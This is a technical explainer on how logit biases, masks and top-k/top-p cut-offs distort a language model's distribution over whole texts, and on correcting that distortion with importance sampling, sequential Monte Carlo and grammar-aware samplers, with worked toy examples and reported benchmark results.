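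The analogy is limited because the older models chose labels before they had read the whole input. Andor, Alberti and colleagues (2016) prove in *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* that this can prevent a model from representing some distributions. Suppose two inputs begin with the same two symbols and differ in the third, and the second symbol needs a different label in each. A step-by-step model has to choose the second label before it reads the third symbol, so its probabilities for the two correct answers add up to at most 1. A globally normalised model can bring both close to 1. Andor and colleagues add that this difference disappears once the step-by-step model can read the entire input before it chooses a label.

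A language model is in that position, because it has the whole prompt and everything it has written so far, and no further input arrives while it writes. It could therefore in principle produce p* one token at a time. The bias prevents this because it is a number fixed in advance, while p* needs a correction that depends on what each token is likely to lead to.

### How small shifts add up

When only one token k has a bias, each step of a text adds the following amount to the KL divergence of the biased model from the base model:

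b × q(k) − log Z.

Suppose a token has a probability of 5% at every step and receives a bias of +0.5. Its probability rises to 8%, a change that a reader would not notice at any single point. In text sampled from the biased model q, each step adds 0.008 on average to log(q/p), where p is the base model. Over 500 tokens this adds up to 4, so a typical text from q is about e⁴, or 55, times as likely under q as under p. Reweighting such texts to represent the base model involves factors of that size.

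This drift away from p is separate from the gap between q and p*. In the previous example, the normaliser is the same at every step whatever the model has written, so for texts of a fixed length q and p* are identical, however far both have moved from the base model. They differ only when the biased token is more likely after some beginnings than others. If a text consists of 100 independent copies of the toy model's two-token choice, with a bias of log 4 on X, KL(q‖p*) is 0.095 per copy and 9.5 in total.

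For top-k and top-p sampling, Gareev and colleagues prove that for some models the gap between the local and global versions grows in proportion to the maximum length. They also prove an upper limit on the divergence, which for top-p at 0.9 is 0.105 per token, or 54 over the 512 tokens they allowed. The theory alone does not determine how close real models come to that limit.

### Which distribution does the user want?

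q is distorted only relative to a stated target, and p* is not always the right target. A logit bias makes a token more or less likely wherever it might come up and otherwise lets the model write as usual, which is often all the user wants. When an AI Dungeon player bans "suddenly", the biased model tells the same kinds of stories in other words. The base model conditioned on never writing "suddenly" would give more probability to stories in which the word was unlikely to begin with. Those stories probably contain fewer surprises, which the player did not ask for.

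The target changes when the question is about the base model. Someone who wants to know which of the base model's answers avoid a word, or in what proportions it would produce the valid outputs of a grammar, needs the conditional distribution, and the biased model gives a wrong answer. The biased model is also wrong for someone who treats the bias as a score for whole texts and wants high-scoring texts that otherwise stay as close as possible to what the base model would write.

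Even then, p* can be undefined when texts vary in length. A bias of +1 on every token, including the end marker, has no effect on q, but under p* it multiplies the weight of each text by e for every token the text contains. A small bias on a single token can cause a similar problem. Suppose that at every step a model stops with probability 1% and writes "the" with probability 5%, so its texts average about 100 tokens. A bias of +0.2 on "the" barely changes the length of the biased model's texts. But the total weight of all texts of a given length now grows with that length, so Z* is infinite. Capping the length makes p* well defined again, but the most likely length is then the longest one permitted.

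Cut-offs and bans push p* the other way, because they remove some weight at every step and nothing restores it. When Gareev and colleagues sampled approximately from the global versions of top-k and top-p, the texts were mostly shorter, more repetitive and less coherent than texts from the ordinary local versions. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model and a cut-off at the top 100 tokens, the local version scored 0.38 on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing, and the global version scored 0.06. They explain this partly by noting that a model caught in a loop puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens, so the cut-off removes almost nothing. Global normalisation therefore favours loops, while local normalisation raises the probability of other texts to make up for what the cut-off removed. The models were small by current standards and the scores were automatic, but the gap was wide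 in most settings.

With temperature, by contrast, sampling from a distribution over whole texts has often worked better than adjusting each token. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, solved 62.8% of the MATH500 problems at a temperature of 0.25 and 70.6% with a sampler that approximates the corresponding power distribution. In tests by Tan and colleagues, however, a version of DeepSeek-Math did about equally well on the same problems with either method, at 43.6% and 43.0%.

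## Can samples from a biased model be reweighted to describe another distribution?

Texts sampled from a biased model q can still be used to describe a different target distribution. Importance sampling weights each text to correct for how much more or less often q produces it than the target distribution would.

Suppose someone wants the average of a quantity f(y) over the base model's texts. It might be the length of a text, or it might be 1 for texts that contain a certain word and 0 for the rest, in which case the average is the probability of the word. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

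Σ p(y) × f(y) = Σ q(y) × (p(y) / q(y)) × f(y).

The left side is an average over texts from p, and the right side is an average over texts from q. So one can draw texts from q, multiply each f(y) by the importance weight w(y) = p(y) / q(y), and take the mean. A text that is twice as likely under q as under p gets a weight of one half. Statisticians call q the proposal. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average for any number of samples, but a single estimate can be far off.

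The identity holds only if the proposal gives some probability to every text for which p(y) × f(y) is not zero, because a text that is never sampled cannot be given a weight (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*).

### The two weights

The biased model's probability for a text is p(y) × exp(B(y)) / (Z1 × … × Zn), where B(y) is the text's total bias and the Zs are the normalisers of the steps. Dividing the base model's probability by this gives the weight that recovers the base model:

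p(y) / q(y) = (Z1 × … × Zn) / exp(B(y)).

Dividing the probability under the globally tilted distribution p* by it gives the weight that reaches p*:

p*(y) / q(y) = (Z1 × … × Zn) / Z*.

The first weight removes the bias, while the second keeps it but normalises once at the end instead of at each step. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) derives the second weight for any score that a sampler can apply token by token.

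We can check both formulas on the toy model that writes A or B and then X or Y, with a bias of log 4 on X. The product of the normalisers is 2.5 for texts that start with A and 1.03 for texts that start with B. Z* is 1.765.

| Text | Biased model q | Weight to recover p | q × weight | Weight to reach p* | q × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AX | 40% | 2.5 / 4 = 0.625 | 25% | 2.5 / 1.765 = 1.416 | 56.7% |
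| AY | 10% | 2.5 | 25% | 1.416 | 14.2% |
| BX | 1.9% | 1.03 / 4 = 0.258 | 0.5% | 1.03 / 1.765 = 0.584 | 1.1% |
| BY | 48.1% | 1.03 | 49.5% | 0.584 | 28.0% |

Z* is unknown for a real model, but it is the same for every text. Self-normalised importance sampling divides the weighted sum of f by the sum of the weights, so constant factors such as Z* cancel, and the product of the normalisers can serve as the weight.

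Suppose ten texts sampled from q are four AX, one AY and five BY. To describe p*, texts that start with A get a weight of 2.5 and BY gets 1.03. Texts that start with A then make up 12.5 / 17.65 = 70.8% of the total weight, which matches their share under p*. The average weight, 1.765, is an estimate of Z*. To describe the base model instead, AX gets a weight of 0.625, AY gets 2.5 and BY gets 1.03. Texts with X then make up 2.5 / 10.15 = 24.6% of the total weight, compared with a true share of 25.5%. These ten texts are close to the expected mix, and a real sample of ten would usually give less accurate estimates.

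Self-normalising introduces a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. It also places a stricter condition on the proposal q, which Owen notes must be able to produce every text that p can produce, even where f is zero. If a bias of +100 forces the token X, for example, the biased model writes AX and BX half the time each, with weights of 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 and 0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01. The plain estimate of the probability of X is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 25.5%, which is correct. The self-normalised estimate is 100%, because every text in the sample contains X. The self-normalised weights do work well for estimating how texts with X begin. They give AX a share of 98%, which undoes the distortion from forcing the token.

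Computing either weight requires information that many programs do not save. The normalisers depend on the biased token's base probability at every step, even when the model sampled a different token. The base log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, which vLLM returns by default, are therefore not enough. A program can record the normalisers while it samples, or it can record each sampled token's log-probability under both p and q. In the second case, subtracting the sum of the log-probabilities under q from the sum under p gives the logarithm of the first weight. Adding B(y) to that gives the logarithm of the product of the normalisers.

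### What a ban leaves out

Reweighting cannot undo a ban, because outputs containing the banned token never appear in the sample. With X banned, the toy model writes AY and BY half the time each. The weights that recover their base-model probabilities are 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 for AY and 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99 for BY. These weights average 0.745 instead of 1, and the missing 0.255 is the base model's probability of writing X. The sample is enough to calculate this total, but not how it divides between AX and BX. A bias of −100 meets the condition in theory, because X keeps a nonzero probability, but in practice X would almost never be sampled. Top-k and top-p cut-offs have the same effect as a ban on every token they drop at each step.

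The banned model can still serve as a proposal for the base model conditioned on the ban. This target gives no probability to the missing texts, so the condition holds. Every allowed text has a total bias of zero, so its weight is the product of the normalisers. In the toy model, self-normalised weights give AY a share of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.99) = 34%, the same as sampling from the base model and discarding every text that contains X.

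Masking is one possible proposal for such a target. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) describes another. The method first samples a text from the model without the constraint, then builds a distribution over nearby texts in which each position is independent of the others. This distribution can be conditioned exactly on the constraint. The method draws samples from the conditioned distribution, weights them by the language model's own probabilities, and resamples them according to those weights.

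### Effective sample size

Weighted samples carry less information than the same number of equally weighted ones. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size equals the number of samples when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates. For the ten texts above, it is 7.9 with the weights that recover the base model and 8.5 with the weights that target p*.

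The loss in effective sample size compounds with length because a text's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. In the earlier example, a token has a probability of 5% at every step and receives a bias of +0.5. If 1,000 texts of 50 tokens each are reweighted to the base model, their effective sample size is about 550. At 500 tokens each, it is about 2.4. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is why reinforcement learning often uses a separate weight for each token.

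Owen points out that the formula's derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers unrelated to f, even though both depend on the same text. For example, a thousand texts from the unbiased base model have equal weights and an effective sample size of 1,000, yet they may contain no examples of what the user wants to measure.

### A rare token

People often reweight biased samples to estimate how often something rare happens. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.00001 at each step, whatever the model has written so far, and every text is 100 tokens long. The probability that the token appears at least once is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. Since we can calculate this probability directly, we can use it to check how well sampling would estimate it.

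Without a bias, one text in a thousand contains the token. According to Owen, the number of samples needed to estimate a probability with a relative standard error of 10% is about 100 divided by that probability, or about 100,000 texts here.

Now multiply the token's odds by 1,000, which takes a bias of 6.9. Its probability rises to 0.99% per step, and a text contains it 0.99 times on average. The normaliser is 1.00999 at every step, so a text in which the token appears h times has the weight

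1.00999¹⁰⁰ / 1,000^h = 2.70 / 1,000^h.

Texts without the token add nothing to the estimate. About 37% of texts contain it exactly once and have a weight of 0.0027, so together they contribute 0.37 × 0.0027 = 0.001, nearly all of the true probability. Texts that contain it twice are also common, but each has a weight of only 0.0000027. Reaching a standard error of 10% now takes about 170 texts, almost 600 times fewer than before.

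A larger bias makes the estimate much worse. Multiplying the token's odds by 100,000 raises its probability to 50% at every step, so a typical text contains it 50 times and has a weight of about 10⁻²²⁰. In the base model, nearly all texts that contain the token contain it once. The biased model generates such a text with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁹, and its weight would be 1.3 × 10²⁵. The product is still 0.001, so the estimate remains unbiased, but only because of texts too rare to appear in any practical sample. An estimate from a million samples would almost certainly be below 10⁻⁹⁰.

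| Odds multiplied by | Average occurrences per text | Texts that contain the token | Texts needed for a 10% standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 63% | 170 |
| 10,000 | 9.1 | 99.99% | 140,000 |
| 100,000 | 50 | practically all | 10³⁰ |

At a factor of 10,000, nearly every text contains the token, and the estimate is already worse than with no bias. The factor doesn't have to be exactly the best value, since a factor of 500 needs about 230 texts and a factor of 2,000 needs about 260.

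### One expected occurrence per text

The best factor in the table gives about one occurrence per text, which is no coincidence. The variance of the estimate depends on the average of w² × f² over texts from q, which equals the average of w × f² over texts from p. Since almost every relevant text from p contains the token once, this average is close to the true probability times the weight of a text with one occurrence. For a text of n tokens and odds multiplied by c, that weight is

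Zⁿ / c, with Z = 1 + (c − 1) × p(k).

A larger c lowers the weight through the division but raises it through the normalisers. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives n × p(k) / Z = 1 / c, or

n × (c × p(k) / Z) = 1.

The term in brackets is the token's probability under the biased model, so the left side is the expected number of occurrences per text. The best bias makes this number 1. For a rare token, the factor is roughly 1 divided by the expected number of occurrences in an unbiased text. That number is 0.001 here, so the factor is roughly 1 / 0.001 = 1,000.

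With the best bias, about 170 texts are enough no matter how rare the token is. A token that appears in one text in a billion needs a factor of a billion instead of a thousand, but it doesn't need more samples.

The rule also limits the damage when the bias misses some of the ways an event can happen. If all biases are positive, a text's weight is at most the product of its normalisers, which it reaches when it contains no biased tokens. This maximum is about 2.7 at one expected occurrence, but about 10³⁰ at a factor of 100,000. For example, someone who biases the token " Paris" to estimate how often GPT-3 names the city will also see a few texts that spell it " par" and "is". Those texts have modest weights under a moderate bias, but under an extreme one they almost never appear, and a single one would outweigh the rest of the sample.

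### Exponential tilting

The rare-token example is a case of exponential tilting, which multiplies a distribution by the exponential of some quantity and renormalises it. Siegmund (1976), in *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests*, used tilting to study statistical tests that add up independent observations until the total crosses an upper or lower limit. He wanted to estimate the probability that the total reaches the upper limit even though the observations tend to push it down. He drew each observation from a distribution tilted towards larger values, then weighted the results to correct for the tilt. His weight has the same form as the one that recovers the base model, with one factor for the total tilt and another for the normalisers.

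In Siegmund's problem, the best tilt leaves the normaliser unchanged. The weight then depends only on the final total, not on the number of steps. Each successful run stops just past the upper limit, so these runs have nearly equal weights. *Rare event simulation for Markov modulated walks* credits Siegmund with the first "logarithmically efficient" method for independent steps without heavy tails. This means roughly that the number of samples needed grows more slowly than any positive power of 1 divided by the event's probability. *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities* (Sadowsky, 1996) later unified and generalised such results.

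This theory explains why a moderate bias works so well when the steps are independent, since q and p* then coincide for texts of a fixed length. In a language model the steps depend on each other, so the probability of the rare token varies from text to text. The product of the normalisers varies too, which adds noise to the weights. A bias that produces one occurrence per text on average may produce none in most texts and dozens in a few.

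Adding more biases can also add noise without making the event more likely. Owen gives the example of estimating how often a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. When Owen sampled every task with four times its usual average length, 10,000 runs had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one run carried 43% of the weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that determined the finishing date, with 200,000 runs, gave a probability of about 0.00003 and a variance about 1,200 times lower than simple sampling. By the same logic, someone estimating how often a model writes a rare phrase should bias the token that makes the phrase likely and leave loosely related words alone.

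### How many samples are enough?

The variance of the weights can overstate how many samples are needed, because texts that almost never appear can dominate it. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that the required number is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence of the target from the proposal, provided the logarithm of the weight does not vary too much. For the 500-token texts with a small bias on a common token, recovering the base model takes about 32 samples by this estimate, compared with roughly 400 by the variance.

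When estimating a small probability with low relative error, the target in their formula is the base model conditioned on the event. For the rare token, the formula gives 1,000 samples with no bias, 2.7 with odds multiplied by 1,000, and 10²⁸ with odds multiplied by 100,000. These numbers show the scale of the problem but are not sample sizes to use in practice, since three texts are too few for a good estimate. Owen calculates that the explicit bound guarantees a reliable answer with 95% confidence only for samples more than six trillion times larger than the formula gives.

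Chatterjee and Diaconis also show that the right tilt sets the average at the event's threshold. To estimate the probability of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, one should toss a coin that comes up heads 90% of the time. Likewise, for "at least one occurrence", the average should be one. However, their printed numbers for the coin example are wrong. They give a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵ and a required sample size of 10²⁸ even with the tilt, which they call impossible. A direct calculation gives a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ and a required sample size on the order of 5, so the tilt works far better than their text suggests.

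Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the approximate rule with an exact one. Their rule uses a text drawn from the base model conditioned on the event, and the ratio of its probability under that distribution to its probability under q. The relative error goes to zero if and only if this ratio becomes negligible compared with the number of samples. For a text with one occurrence of the rare token, the ratio is 2.7 at a factor of 1,000 and 1.3 × 10²⁸ at a factor of 100,000. Beh and colleagues also prove that the number of samples in which the event occurs must grow without limit, but the case at a factor of 100,000 shows that this is not sufficient.

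The perfect proposal is the base model conditioned on the event, since every text then has the same weight. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that sampling from it is generally intractable. In the rare-token example, nearly every text from the perfect proposal would contain the token exactly once. A factor of 1,000 produces texts fairly close to this, while a factor of 100,000 produces texts in which half the tokens are the rare one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "under-coverage" for the general problem, in which a proposal makes the event frequent but rarely produces it in the ways that are most likely under the base model.

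### Warning signs and safeguards

A failed estimate can look precise. With the odds multiplied by 100,000, a million texts give an estimate close to zero and an equally small standard error, because the sample is missing the texts that would have revealed the variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this is a general flaw in using the estimated variance to decide when to stop sampling. For any chosen tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably meet it, whatever the two distributions are. The sample size in their proof is impractically large, about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, but they show the same failure in a simulation with up to a million samples.

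They suggest measuring the share of the total weight held by the largest weight, averaged over repeated samples. If this share is above about 1%, the sample is too small. A small share doesn't prove that the sample is large enough, as they show with a proposal that is uniform over N points when one of those points holds about half of the target's probability. Until that point is sampled, all the weights are equal, so the share can be small even though the sample misses about half of the target's probability.

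The same caution applies to the effective sample size. Both measures would reveal the extreme bias on the rare token, because each additional occurrence divides a text's weight by 100,000, so the text with the fewest occurrences would carry most of the total weight. But they can't detect a kind of text that is missing from the sample.

A defensive mixture protects against this. It takes a fixed share α of the texts from the base model and the rest from the biased model, and computes every weight against the mixture:

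w(y) = p(y) / (α × p(y) + (1 − α) × q(y)).

No weight can exceed 1/α, so a share of 10% limits the weights to 10, however large the bias is. The estimate then needs at most about ten times as many texts as simple sampling, instead of 10³⁰. Owen warns that the mixture can do worse than the biased model alone when that model would have been an excellent proposal. The mixture's weights take little compute for a logit bias, because one pass of the model over a text gives its probability with and without the bias.

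A mixture can also combine several strengths of bias, which helps when nobody knows the best one in advance. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) do this with whole-text tilts in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. The tilts' normalising constants are unknown, so the method estimates them together from the pooled samples.

### Reweighting during generation

Ordinary importance sampling applies the weights only after the texts are complete, even if it was clear early on that some of them would count for almost nothing. Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the sample along the way. It writes many texts in parallel and repeats three steps, which Loula and colleagues call extend, reweight and resample:

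1. The biased model adds a token to each unfinished text.
2. The program multiplies each text's weight by the new factor, which is the step's normaliser if the target is p* or the base model conditioned on a ban.
3. The program draws a new set of texts from the current set, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and gives them all the same weight. Texts with high weights are copied, and texts with low weights tend to disappear.

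In the toy model with p* as the target, suppose 50 of 100 texts start with A and 50 with B. The normaliser for the second token depends only on the first token, so the program can compute it before drawing the second token. The resulting weights are 2.5 for texts that start with A and 1.03 for texts that start with B, and resampling with them leaves about 71 texts that start with A. The biased model then adds X to 80% of those, giving about 57 texts that read AX, which matches p*.

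Resampling adds randomness, so programs usually resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. Loula and colleagues mention a threshold of one third of the number of texts. In the toy model, the effective sample size is still 85 out of 100, so a program with that threshold would keep the weights.

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) proposed sequential Monte Carlo for large language models and reported that it takes about as much computation as beam search, an older method that also develops several texts at once. It is especially useful for bans that can lead to a dead end. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is banned from writing words longer than five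 letters and has just written "30-yr fixed mortg". Almost all the probability of the next token is on forbidden continuations, so the normaliser is close to zero. Masking alone would force the model to continue with something unlikely. Sequential Monte Carlo will probably replace the text with a copy of a better one.

For a fixed list of banned tokens, the normaliser is easy to compute because it is the sum of the probabilities of all the other tokens. But some constraints require checking each candidate separately, which is slow with a vocabulary of 100,000. Lipkin and colleagues show that an unbiased estimate of the normaliser is enough. In the simplest version, the program draws tokens from the base model until it finds an allowed one, which becomes the next token. It then repeats the search and counts the rejected draws in both. If there were r in total, 1 / (r + 1) is an unbiased estimate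 of the normaliser.

Loula and colleagues compared sequential Monte Carlo with ordinary importance sampling on four tasks, including writing database queries and designing molecules. On three of them, sequential Monte Carlo did at least as well with a tenth as many texts. The comparison also included checks such as running partial programs, so not all of the gain came from correcting the masks.

Resampling cannot account for problems that lie further ahead. In the toy model, only one token remains, so one normaliser contains everything about the future. In a longer text, an opening that leads to a dead end 50 tokens later keeps its full weight until the model reaches that point. By then, most of the surviving texts may share the same opening. *Sampling for Quality (2026)* notes this loss of diversity as a drawback of resampling.

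If the program resamples towards the base model at every step, it removes the rare tokens that the bias was meant to produce. In the rare-token example, each occurrence of the token divides a text's weight by 1,000, so the text would almost certainly disappear at the next resampling. Someone who wants to measure a rare event therefore has to keep the weights until the end, or resample towards a target that favours texts likely to reach the event. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models (2026)* describes a method that needs no biased model, because it samples from the base model and shifts the sampling effort towards the most promising partial texts.

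## How large is the distortion in real models, and what does removing it cost?

Most measurements of how much a bias distorts a real model's distribution over whole texts come from grammar-constrained decoding, which forces the output into a required format such as JSON or SQL. A grammar is the set of rules that defines the valid texts. At each step, a parser checks the text so far against the grammar, and the sampler bans every token that could not lead to a valid text. The target p* is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being valid.

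### How far masked output is from the target

In the 17-string example from *The Parser Already Knows*, the grammar accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string that starts with 1. For a model that picks each digit at random, masking raises the probability of 00000 from 1/17 to 1/2 and leaves the other 16 strings with 1/32 each.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) present this grammar in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* and test it on Mixtral, an open model. They asked for a binary string that ends with a 1. About 90% of the answers did without the mask, but only 30% did with it. Under the mask, a string that starts with 0 must be 00000, which ends in the wrong digit. A string that starts with 1 can also fail, because the mask ends it after five digits, whatever the fifth one is.

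In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between masked output and the target for Qwen3-8B, another open model, on formats small enough to list every valid string. They used the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of texts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, and in the 17-string example it is 1/2 − 1/17 = 0.44. The distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, and reached 0.996 for strings of balanced brackets. The bracket case is extreme because, without masking, the model would write a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. The figure also depends on the set-up, since their comparison of remedies starts from a distance of 0.418 on the same bracket language. Some simpler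 patterns showed only small gaps.

*The Parser Already Knows* reports KL divergences of the target from masked output for 14 grammars of short formulas, using the open model Mistral-7B. They range from 0.006 to 0.52 and average 0.16. These values may be too low, because the measurement covers only the valid strings that appeared in 1,000 free samples from the model and rescales both distributions to that set. It would miss a string that is common in masked output but very rare in free samples, such as 00000 for Mixtral.

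Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars that accept the same strings give the same mask at every step, so rewriting a grammar this way can speed up the parser but does not change the distortion. Speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft tokens for the large model to check, does not change it either, because the check preserves the target distribution, which is the masked one when a mask is applied. Nie and colleagues confirmed this in 33 combinations of model and grammar, where the samples stayed within 0.007 of the masked distribution.

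### Sampling until a text is valid

Rejection sampling produces exact samples from the target by drawing whole texts from the base model until one is valid. The number of attempts depends on how often the model gets the format right unaided. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B needed about two attempts per valid query when answering questions with SQL. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the same model was asked for test scripts for a database program, only 2 of 500 outputs satisfied the grammar.

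Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, the first method that learns from earlier samples. It starts with ordinary masking, records how much probability the mask removed at each step, and lowers the weight of the openings that led there. In the two-token toy model with X banned, one sample that starts with A shows that half of A's continuations are invalid, so ASAp cuts A's weight from 0.5 to 0.25. Once a sample has also started with B, B's weight falls to 0.495, and the next first token is A with probability 0.25 / 0.745 = 34%, which matches the target. A real grammar has far too many openings to visit them all. In Park and colleagues' tests, the estimates for some problems had barely improved after 2,000 samples, and the early samples are as distorted as those from ordinary masking.

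CARS, the method of Parys and colleagues, keeps a similar record but samples freely and rejects invalid texts instead of forcing them to a valid end. Accepted texts therefore follow the target distribution from the first sample, and the record only reduces the number of rejections. The record grows quickly because CARS adds all the forbidden tokens along a text's path, including those the model did not sample. In the paper's example with simple sums, one failed output removes more than 60% of the probability from future draws, while recording only the failed string would remove 9%.

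CARS needed 440 attempts to collect 100 valid XML files, while plain rejection sampling still had fewer than 100 after 2,000 attempts. CARS still needs many attempts when the model breaks the format late in a text and in many unrelated ways, because each failure then rules out very little. On one set of database scripts, it also failed to collect 100 valid texts within 2,000 attempts.

### Correcting masked samples

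Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from a masked sample and improves it in steps. At each step, the method of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues proposes a new valid text and decides at random whether to switch to it. In the simplest version, the proposal is a fresh masked sample, and the probability of switching is the new text's importance weight divided by the current text's, capped at 1. For a mask, the weight is the product of the normalisers, which the program already has.

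In the toy model with X banned, AY has a weight of 0.5 and BY a weight of 0.99. A chain at AY always accepts a move to BY, while a chain at BY accepts a move to AY only 0.5 / 0.99 = 51% of the time. In the long run, the chain spends 34% of its steps at AY, which is the correct share.

Other versions keep the beginning of the current text and regenerate the rest. On grammars for short formulas, ten steps of the simplest version cut the measured KL divergence to about a fifth of its value under masking, and the versions that regenerate only part of the text cut it by a little over half. These factors are a rough guide, because Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues measured the divergence from the base model, which exceeds the divergence from the target by a constant. Ten steps also take about ten times as much computation as one masked sample.

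Another approach estimates, before choosing a token, how likely the base model is to finish the text validly after it. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* trains a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. This much simpler model makes it possible to compute the total probability of all valid continuations exactly. The sampler combines the two models' next-token probabilities, and sequential Monte Carlo then corrects for errors in the hidden Markov model's approximation. Generating the training data and fitting the hidden Markov model takes a few hours on one GPU. After that, each token takes 3 to 10 times as long as in unconstrained generation, depending on the hidden Markov model's size, whereas an ordinary mask adds 8%.

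Ordinary masks also let a model keep opening brackets until it reaches the token limit. With a limit of 128 tokens and four texts generated in parallel, about 5% of JSON outputs were invalid under an ordinary mask. A part of the same method that takes less compute fixes this by also checking whether the text can still end within the limit. This check removed all of these failures and slowed generation by 10%.

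*The Parser Already Knows* gets its estimate from information the parser has already computed. Its method, SHIM, draws 1,000 unconstrained samples per grammar and records whether each finished text is valid. A small statistical model then learns to predict validity from the parser's current state and the candidate token. During generation, the sampler adds the logarithm of the predicted probability to each allowed token's logit. SHIM is therefore a context-dependent logit bias that approximates the missing log V. Fitting it takes at most five minutes.

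The averages for the 14 grammars of short formulas show the trade-off.

| Method | Average KL divergence from the target | Seconds per text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking | 0.16 | 3.0 |
| ASAp, 100 samples per grammar | 0.35 | 16.6 |
| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.6 |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.5 |

The limit of 100 samples put ASAp at a disadvantage because it converges slowly, but a longer run would have taken too long. On a full SQL grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single text. SHIM with logistic regression was faster than masking, probably because its texts ended sooner. It is less reliable on SQL. It came closer to the target than masking on three of the four queries tested, but on the fourth, the only one that joined two tables, its divergence was 0.375, compared with 0.251 for masking.

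Nie and colleagues tested an even simpler estimate that looks one token ahead and needs no training. It slowed generation by less than 1% and reduced the distance from the target by 14% on the bracket language, but increased the distance for some JSON formats. Computing the exact probability of a valid ending reduced the distance by 97%, but this is feasible only for small or simple grammars. For grammars in general, the problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle.

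### Does a more faithful sample do the task better?

Parys and colleagues ran most of these methods with Llama 3.1 8B on 1,034 questions from Spider, a benchmark in which a model answers questions by writing database queries. A query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query.

| Method | Correct queries | Texts sampled per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.0 |
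| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.1 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.1 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo, 10 steps | 56.9% | 10 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 texts | 56.7% | 10 |

All the corrections gained four to five percentage points, and the differences between them are within the noise. The exact method that needs the least compute is therefore the obvious choice for this task, and even plain rejection sampling only doubles the compute. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* found a similar gain with the same model on 500 Spider questions. With masking alone, the model answered 59.8% correctly. Reweighting four masked texts raised this to 65.4%, and reweighting eight to 67.2%.

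The better-informed proposals improved accuracy less. With eight texts, the hidden Markov model brought accuracy to 69.1%, a difference of about ten questions. With a single text, and therefore no reweighting, its accuracy was 56.2%, lower than the plain mask's. The model's look-ahead is approximate, so it introduces errors that reweighting has to remove.

Faithful samples also help when the task needs variety. Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs, and it works best when the initial inputs exercise different parts of the code. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used 100 texts from each method as initial inputs for a database program. Tests built from the masked texts reached 28.3% of the branches in the program's code, and tests from the best Markov chain version reached 33.7%. Among the three Markov chain versions, however, those closer to the target reached fewer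 branches. The differences were small, but the base model's distribution is only a proxy for what a tester wants, so matching it more closely need not produce better tests.

Park and colleagues found that using ASAp instead of masking had no strong effect on tasks overall, but had large effects in both directions on single problems. On one program-writing problem, ASAp was correct in 1,588 of 2,000 samples and masking in only 12. On another, ASAp was correct 69 times and masking 363 times. They attribute the second result to ASAp converging slowly while masking happened to favour the most likely answer.

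Someone who wants only one good answer may not need a faithful sample. *GrammarRL* (2026) compared ways of choosing one answer under a grammar. On the Gloss task, greedy decoding scored 0.339 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. Sampling several candidates and re-ranking them scored 0.346 but took about ten times as much computation. Beam search, which looks for the most likely text, scored 0.380 with three times as much computation.

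### When the format itself is the problem

Some of the harm people attribute to masking would remain even if the sampler matched p* exactly. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only a JSON object with the answer. The masked model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. At several early steps, the tokens the format allowed had almost no probability, because the model would otherwise have begun with ordinary prose.

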